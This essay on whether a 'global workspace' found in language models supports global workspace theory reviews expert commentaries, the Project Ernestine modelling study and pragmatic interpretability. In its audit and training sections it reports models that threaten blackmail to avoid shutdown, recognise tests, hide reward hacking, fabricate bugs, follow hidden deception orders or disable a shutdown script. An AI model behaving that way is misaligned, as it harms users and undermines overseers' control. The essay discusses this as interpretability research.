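Anthropic showed drafts to outside experts and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Two of the experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had developed the neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. They call the finding a landmark and think the theory deserves some of the credit, because it gave the researchers a more concrete idea of what to look for than other theories of consciousness could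 have.

Dehaene and Naccache were less satisfied with the evidence for ignition. When a person becomes aware of a stimulus, activity spreads suddenly through much of the brain after about a quarter of a second and then sustains itself. A weaker stimulus produces a local response that dies away. At the threshold of awareness, the same stimulus can produce either response. They asked whether anything in the model switches on in this all-or-none way.

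Gurnee and colleagues later added an experiment on this, using sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country. They replaced the country with a blend of two. In the early layers, the model's internal state followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, where the workspace begins, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly when the proportions passed a threshold.

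This matches one part of ignition well. But the whole internal state switched, though the part in the J-space switched somewhat more sharply. The researchers also cite earlier work that found similarly sharp boundaries in the middle layers of networks. The switch may therefore be a general feature of those layers rather than a gate into the workspace. The result also doesn't show that a winning representation sustains itself, as it does in the brain.

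Competition for the workspace should also make it hard to do two things at once. The model could keep two concepts in the readout at the same position. It had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while also thinking about something else, but Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss as moderate and doubt that the limits are the same as in people.

They also note that the model has almost no activity of its own, since it responds to text and then stops. Successive layers might do some of what the brain's loops do, and the model's output gives it a slower loop. They are less concerned that the J-space shares its units with everything else in the network, whereas they expect the brain to have special neurons for its workspace. They regard this as an implementation detail that matters to neuroscience but hardly affects whether a machine could have the same functions.

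Their most useful contribution may be the tests they proposed. One comes from experiments in which people have to override an automatic response, which requires the workspace according to the theory. In Anthropic's version, the model was given a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country it suggested or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it name France about five times as often when it was supposed to name another country. In another test, the first word of a list determined the last. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space hurts the model's prediction of the last word when other words come between the two, but not when they are adjacent. Both results follow from the theory and could easily have turned out differently, so they are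 better evidence for it than resemblances noticed afterwards.

### Three claims of increasing strength

The second commentary is by Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. They separate three claims that a reader could easily confuse.

The weakest claim is that the model has a privileged set of representations, which it can report, control and reason with more freely than the others. They think the evidence for this is strong, and the comparison between the J-space and the rest supports that view.

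The second claim is that these representations form a privileged stream. If they do, the same mechanisms control what enters the stream and how its contents affect the rest of the network, and its current contents influence what enters next. If not, the model might have one mechanism that makes some representations useful for arithmetic and another that makes others useful for creative writing. The lens would find both, because both affect later words, but the J-space would be a list the researchers compiled rather than a part of the model.

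Butlin and colleagues see inconclusive signs of a stream in three of the findings. The limited capacity suggests that contents compete for shared space, but the lens may miss some concepts that are present, so the count could be wrong. In reasoning, earlier contents shape later ones, as when 21 leads to 42, but this doesn't show that everything in the J-space affects what comes next. The attention heads that carry J-space patterns look like a shared mechanism, but their high scores are averages, so each head might carry only some of the patterns. Butlin and colleagues would find this evidence more convincing if a head carried nearly all the patterns.

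They also question how much the broad influence of J-space patterns shows. The lens selects patterns that have large effects on the output, so large effects inside the network should be unsurprising too.

The strongest claim is that the model has a workspace as the theory describes it. This requires limited capacity, separate modules that all receive the broadcast, and a process in which the current contents help select the next ones. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found separate modules. A language model may instead consist of many overlapping circuits, some simple and some elaborate, in which case it is unclear what broadcast to every module would mean. Butlin and colleagues still don't object to the name "global workspace", since the theory may be an idealised description even of the human brain.

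### A simpler reason to expect a working memory

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, accepts that the J-space reveals something important but takes no firm position on whether it is a global workspace. His argument for expecting such a store doesn't mention brains.

If a model works out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, some layer has to compute 7 and a later layer has to use it. Only the internal state passes from layer to layer, so it must contain the 7. Many calculations can also produce or use the same concept. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which of them the text will require. Representing "basketball" the same way wherever it comes from is efficient, because any later circuit can then use it. One common use of a concept is to output the word for it, so the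 shared pattern is likely to line up with that word, which is why the lens can find it.

This argument predicts much of what Gurnee and colleagues found, including unspoken steps in the middle layers, swaps that change the answer, and one pattern for France that serves questions about both its capital and its language. Nanda also expects that a circuit that works with only one other circuit won't need the shared format, which would explain the line breaks. These results therefore give little reason to favour global workspace theory over the simpler account.

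The simpler account doesn't predict that the store has little room, that its contents compete, or that entry is sudden. It also doesn't obviously predict deliberate control. Nanda was surprised that telling a model to think about something made it more prominent than telling the model not to, and has no good explanation for this. Evidence that favors the theory over the simpler account therefore has to come from findings like these, which, apart from the experiment on avoiding France, are among the less settled results.

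Nanda also worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose internals anyone can inspect. They built the lens from only 25 prompts. That should be enough, because Anthropic's lens worked nearly as well with 10 prompts as with 1,000.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model is about to name | A weak effect in the expected direction |
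| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Similar, but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the workspace |
| Unspoken steps in prompts in several languages | Replicated |
| Unspoken steps in two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

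Nanda counts this as a replication of the core claims, and thinks a weaker model or mistakes in their own work could explain the failures. That may be right, but two-step reasoning is one of the central results, and on Qwen it has another possible explanation. The representations of "France" and "Paris" may both consist largely of a general pattern for French things. Swapping "France" would then change the answer to a question about a capital because it also roughly swaps "Paris". In Claude, the difference in timing is evidence against this explanation. Until someone finds the same difference in other models, the evidence that unspoken steps pass through the J-space comes mainly from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't inspect.

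The group also made a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the readout when the model read an ambiguous sentence, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Normally the model explained the pun. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these phrases, it tended to miss such jokes, and in one reply it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. The result is preliminary, because suppressing a pattern can also damage a model in other ways. If it holds up, the J-space can contain a description of what the model is about to do as well as the facts it is working with.

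### Which parts of the theory can be missing

On Craver's view, a partial match is enough if it includes the parts the explanation relies on. So whether global workspace theory explains a language model depends on which behaviour someone wants to explain.

| What needs explaining | What the theory's explanation relies on | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| After a swap, the model names the wrong language but keeps writing in the right one | A shared store that some tasks use and others bypass | Good evidence in Claude |
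| Removing "France" makes it hard to avoid saying "France" | Use of the store to override an automatic response | One experiment with a clear result |
| Unrelated words soon drop out of the readout | Competition for limited room | A limit, but no known mechanism of entry |
| A blend of two countries ends up as one of them | Sudden, self-sustaining entry into the store | A sudden switch, but not only in the J-space |
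| The model uses a fact from many pages earlier | Loops that keep the fact active | No such loops, since attention retrieves it |

In the first two rows, the theory does not need the brain's loops, because the explanation does not involve them. In the last row, the theory would give the wrong explanation. An engineer who wanted to know why a model had lost track of an early fact should look at attention, not at how long the J-space can keep something active.

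The missing modules are harder to dismiss than the missing loops. Dehaene and Naccache can treat loops as the brain's way of doing what layers do in a network, which makes the difference one of implementation, the lowest of Marr's three levels. But modules are part of the organisation that the theory describes, because the workspace exists to let them share information. In a language model, every layer reads the same internal state, so anything in it is in principle available to every later layer. Later layers respond more strongly to the J-space than to the rest of that state. The model may have needed a common format for its intermediate results rather than a way for isolated parts to communicate.

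If researchers dropped the requirements for modules, competition and sudden entry, as well as loops, only a store that many processes can use would remain. That description fits both Nanda's working memory and a shared variable in an ordinary computer program. It would still be true of Claude, but global workspace theory would add nothing to it.

The best next step is therefore to study how content enters the J-space. Suppose researchers found the parts of the network that control whether the length of a line enters it. If the theory is right, the same parts should control the entry of a country or a planned rhyme, and filling the J-space with an unrelated problem should make it harder for the length to enter. If each kind of content has its own route and none interferes with the others, the model has only what Butlin and colleagues call a privileged set.

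## Whether usefulness counts in a theory's favour

Global workspace theory helped Anthropic's researchers decide what to look for in Claude, and it would have done so even if it were wrong about language models. This help is a good reason to use the theory, but whether it is also a reason to believe the theory depends on what kind of help it was.

### Three kinds of usefulness

People call a theory useful when it helps someone understand a system, when it helps someone predict or change the system, or when it leads researchers to run an experiment that nobody would otherwise have run.

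The fact that a theory helps someone understand is very weak evidence that it is true. The story about the tired agent was false, but it helped the treasurer with the next week's filing.

The fact that a theory suggested an experiment isn't by itself evidence for the theory either. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake biting its own tail gave him the idea that benzene is a ring, but chemists believe in the ring because of later experiments. A long record would be different, because if a theory's suggestions worked out much more often than other people's guesses, that would need explaining. But to judge the record we would also have to know about the suggestions that failed, and researchers seldom publish those.

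That leaves prediction and control, which is where philosophers have argued most about whether success is a sign of truth.

### Would success be luck if the theory were false?

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument that usefulness counts in a theory's favour. He wrote in 1975 that realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. The argument works best for predictions that nobody could have built into the theory. ACT-R's prediction that interference between two practised tasks won't exceed 50 milliseconds is a fair example.

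The usual reply is that false theories have made predictions just as impressive. In 1818, Augustin Fresnel proposed a theory of light as waves. Siméon Denis Poisson, who didn't believe it, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. But Fresnel thought the waves travelled through an ether that filled all of space, and physicists no longer think the ether exists. In 1981, the philosopher Larry Laudan included the ether theory in a list of theories that were successful but turned out to be false.

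Scientists also use assumptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. It predicts tyre pressure well, but nobody concludes from this that molecules have no size.

Realists have a good answer to both cases: they give credit only to the parts of a theory that the prediction needed. Light passing every point on the disc's edge travels the same distance to the centre of the shadow, so the waves arrive in step and reinforce one another. This calculation does not use the ether. Likewise, the gas law's success supports the claim that pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls. Philip Kitcher made a similar distinction in 1993, between the assumptions needed to derive a prediction and those that are not.

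Because a cognitive architecture has many parts, one correct prediction may support its account of timing but not its account of memory.

### A model that beat common sense about telephone operators

*Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) describes an unusually clear test of a cognitive model in a workplace. New England Telephone was considering new workstations for the operators who answered when a customer dialled 0. Its parent company, NYNEX, estimated that cutting one second from the average call would be worth about $3 million a year. The new workstation removed at least one keystroke from most calls and filled the screen faster. A simple calculation based on these advantages predicted that calls would take almost 20% less operator time.

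Gray and colleagues modelled the calls with a version of GOMS, a method for analysing skilled work that Newell had developed with Stuart Card and Thomas Moran. GOMS stands for goals, operators (here, elementary actions such as reading a code or pressing a key), methods and selection rules. Their version breaks each call into small steps of perceiving, thinking and moving, and lets steps overlap. The call then takes as long as its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before.

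Suppose a customer on a call takes 4 seconds to read out a card number. Meanwhile the operator presses two keys, which take 0.3 seconds each. Once the customer has finished, the operator presses a third key, which takes 0.4 seconds, so the call lasts 4.4 seconds. A new workstation removes one of the early keys but puts the last one further away, so that it takes 0.6 seconds. The operator now spends 0.9 seconds on keys instead of 1.0, but the call lasts 4.6 seconds. Removing the early key saves no time, because the operator pressed it while the customer was still reading.

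The researchers modelled the new workstation from the manufacturer's specifications, without having watched anyone use it, and predicted that it would be slower than the old one. In a four-month field trial that NYNEX had scheduled regardless, 24 operators used the new workstations while 24 others, matched for speed, kept the old ones. In the first month, the new group took 8.8% longer per call. Part of that difference came from operators learning the new system, so the researchers based their main comparison on the remaining three months.

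| Basis | Time per call on the new workstation |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation | Almost 20% less |
| Trial, counting each kind of call equally | 4.8% more (1.05 seconds) |
| Trial, weighted by how common each kind of call is | 3.4% more (0.65 seconds) |

The last figure amounts to almost $2 million a year in extra costs. It also implies an average call of about 19 seconds, so the saving expected from the simple calculation would have been worth around $11 million.

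The models deserve some credit for being true as well as useful. The simple calculation assumed that operators did one step at a time, while the models allowed steps to overlap, and the two predicted changes in opposite directions. If operators had done one thing at a time, removing steps should have helped. It didn't, so the trial supports the models' assumption that steps overlap.

It supports much less about the rest of the mind. Ritter and Young note that models of this family can save millions of dollars but don't themselves indicate how people do the information processing a task requires. A total can also be accurate when its parts are not. The models started from one scripted call of each kind, and for 6 of the 15 kinds the script's length differed by more than 20% from that of real calls on the old workstation. In one script, the customer volunteered so much information that the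 call took almost twice as long as usual. But the errors largely cancelled, so when weighted by frequency, the scripts' overall length was within about 2% of that of real calls. Gray and colleagues also say that the models predicted how the slowdown would vary between kinds of call, but in the trial that variation wasn't statistically significant overall.

### Nanda's four claims

Researchers who study language models need to be just as careful about which claim a success supports. In his commentary, published alongside Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda separates four claims in Anthropic's work on the workspace.

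| Claim | What it holds | Nanda's view |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | The model keeps some intermediate results in a shared "cognitive space" | Persuaded, and thinks it by far the most interesting |
| Methodological | The Jacobian lens finds this space, and does so better than an older lens | Persuaded |
| Pragmatic | The lens is useful in practice, for example in audits | Somewhat persuaded |
| Philosophical | The space is analogous to a global workspace | No strong opinion, and the least interesting to him |

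He grants that the analogy seems to have made useful predictions about the lens, but warns that it is easy to read too much into such matches after seeing the results. His ranking makes sense for someone working to make models safer, because an auditor can use the lens without deciding whether Claude resembles a brain. But only the philosophical claim is about whether a theory of the human mind explains Claude, so the ranking makes less sense for someone who wants to answer that question.

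### Reading the J-space during an audit

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports several uses of the lens in alignment audits, in which researchers check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read company emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised the situation as a test.

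Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for words like these from the workspace layers and ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, up from 0 of 180. In most runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on suspecting a test.

Nanda has a more mundane explanation for part of this. Removing the pattern for "test" makes the model less likely to write the word, and what a model writes while reasoning affects what it does next. One could check this by preventing the model from writing the word without changing its internal state. If blackmail rose as much as it did when the pattern was removed, the original experiment would provide little evidence about silent thoughts.

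In other cases, the lens is used only to read, without removing anything. Auditors gave Opus 4.5 fake search results reporting that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and described made-up progress in interpretability instead. As the model read the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on a first reading.

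He was also impressed by a test on a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout at the start of its answers to ordinary questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared in the readout from a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the older lens showed neither word. But training on a narrow topic may keep that topic constantly active in a model, so an aim acquired more naturally might be harder to detect.

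Nanda expects the lens to produce many false alarms and to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. So the lens is useful mainly in the third way, by prompting checks an auditor would not have thought of.

None of this requires a workspace. An auditor who had never heard of Baars would get the same list from the lens. The theory might still help predict where the lens will fail. Gurnee and colleagues say that misbehaviour made automatic by training could bypass the J-space, as automatic tasks bypass the workspace in the theory. But Nanda's simpler account of a shared working memory also implies that this could happen.

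### Training a model on reflections that nobody will ask for

Counterfactual reflection training, a method that Gurnee and colleagues derived from the workspace account, may provide better support for it. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say, then changing what it would say if asked to reflect should change how it behaves when nobody asks. They tested the method on Haiku 4.5.

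1. They took 10,000 tasks, let the model work on each, and stopped it at a random point.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the model write an answer with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They then deleted the principles from the example.
4. They trained the model on the answers alone, so it got no direct practice in doing the tasks more honestly.

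In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. The first test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. The model had to summarise progress, and a grader scored each summary from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting it as real. The second test used 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, such as by exaggerating legal risks to bring in more fees. Scores ran from 0 for refusing and telling the user to 1 for carrying out the order.

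After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the readout before the model answered. The researchers then removed the patterns for such words from both the original and the trained model, 176 patterns for the first test and 63 for the second.

| Test | Model | Score | Score with the patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bugs | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabricated bugs | Trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
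| Hidden orders | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden orders | Trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The result for the fabricated bugs is very clear. Removing the patterns did nothing to the original model and took away most of the trained model's improvement. The result for the hidden orders is much less clear, because removing the patterns made the original model worse too. With the patterns gone from both models, the trained one was still better by 0.25, compared with 0.33 before. About three quarters of the improvement therefore remained and must depend on something else. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it depends on other contents of the workspace or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

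They present the experiment as corroboration of the workspace account. Nanda calls it "very cool" but thinks that various theories of how language models work could have motivated it. I think he is right about what it supports, and a small calculation shows why. For any two rival accounts,

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result on account A / chance of it on account B)

Suppose someone is undecided between global workspace theory and a plain shared working memory, and thinks the training had a 90% chance of succeeding if the first is right and 80% if the second is. After the success, the probability of the workspace rises only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the rival view is that a model's statements about honesty are as separate from its conduct as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of addition was from the way it added. Success might have had only a 10% chance on that view,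 so the same result raises the probability of a shared store from 50% to about 90%. The numbers are invented, but the contrast between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact values.

Without the removal experiment, the success of the training does even less to favour the theory over alternatives. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on written reasoning shaped a model's behaviour in the same context after the writing was gone. Someone who knew that work might have predicted the gain in honesty without any view about shared memory.

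The experiment could test the workspace theory specifically if it involved competition for limited room. Researchers could ask the model to hold a multi-step sum in mind while it summarises its progress. If the J-space has little room, the sum should crowd out "honestly" and make the summary less honest. Letting the model write the sum out should then make the summary more honest again. If the J-space were a shared memory with plenty of room, there would be no reason to expect either effect.

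### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

Some researchers would say this question matters less than whether the training works. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that by then Nanda thought the most ambitious version of that project was probably dead. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones.

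Its main argument is that researchers fool themselves easily. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many units, only a few of which are active at once. It measured progress largely by how closely these units reproduced the original activity. The match improved, but nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on the units would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this seems to have been mostly false.

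Google DeepMind also cites an earlier audit of Sonnet 4.5, in which the model showed no misbehaviour because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers weakened that recognition with a steering vector, a direction they subtracted from the model's internal state, and misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the far more elaborate autoencoders did no better. The J-space experiment on blackmail later got a similar result, though on a different measure. So a method that didn't rely on a theory of the workspace had already achieved much the same effect.

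A proxy task can test understanding, as long as the hypothesis makes a prediction that could fail. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown did, the model always complied.

Google DeepMind itself raises a serious objection, that people who optimise for a proxy may lose sight of what it is meant to measure. A lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every model that lies more carefully.

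Another objection comes from a reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, who argues that asking in advance how research will be useful steers people away from the deepest discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said what their theories would be good for. A second reader replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, so anyone who thinks modest steps could be enough should prefer them. They could both be right about different problems. A later essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, goes further, calling the pragmatic approach "quietly broken" and objecting to keeping interpretability's tools while judging success by a chosen downstream measure.

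Practical tasks mostly compare methods, which is their biggest limitation for judging explanations. The steering vector matched the autoencoders, which was a reason to use steering vectors but revealed little about how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test. Google DeepMind more or less accepts this, saying that most contributions to safety from studying today's models are about method, because findings about a particular model may not carry over.

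The workspace research has since given both sides some evidence. It began with a question about conscious access and produced a tool that Nanda thinks is worth rebuilding for Gemini, which fits the objection about curiosity. But the audits made the tool look useful, and without them Nanda would have had less reason to rebuild it. Google DeepMind had already described Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which helped produce the work, as unusually good at open-ended exploration, with practical tasks as a check at the end. This is also only one success, and we don't know how many similar projects produced nothing useful.

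### Does removing the architecture's terms lose any prediction?

One way to test whether a cognitive architecture contributes to an explanation is to replace its terms with the plainest available description and see which predictions can no longer be made.

| Prediction | What to remove | Does the prediction survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The new workstation will slow operators down | Steps that overlap | No, adding up the savings predicts faster calls |
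| The lens will show "injection" in fake search results | The workspace | Yes |
| Removing ethical patterns will undo reflection training | The workspace, but not the shared memory | Yes |
| Holding a sum in mind will weaken reflection training | Competition for limited room | No, but this is a proposal and not a result |

Every theory, including the theory of atoms, would fail the test if it were taken literally. In 1953, William Craig proved that for any theory written in a suitable formal language, one can construct another with the same observable consequences and none of the theoretical terms. But Craig's replacement is in effect an endless list of the original theory's results, and nobody could write the list without the original. The test should therefore be whether someone who lacked the terms would have made the prediction beforehand.

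That can be tested by comparing two groups of researchers. One group learns global workspace theory, and the other learns only how the lens works and why a shared memory might be useful to a network. Both predict the results of 50 new experiments on a model that neither has studied, and say how confident they are. If the first group does clearly better, the theory adds something that the plain description lacks. If the two do equally well, "workspace" is a convenient word for what the lens finds. The same test could be run for ACT-R on the agent in the predator game, comparing people who have learned ACT-R with people who have only the agent's past moves and a standard method for finding similar cases.
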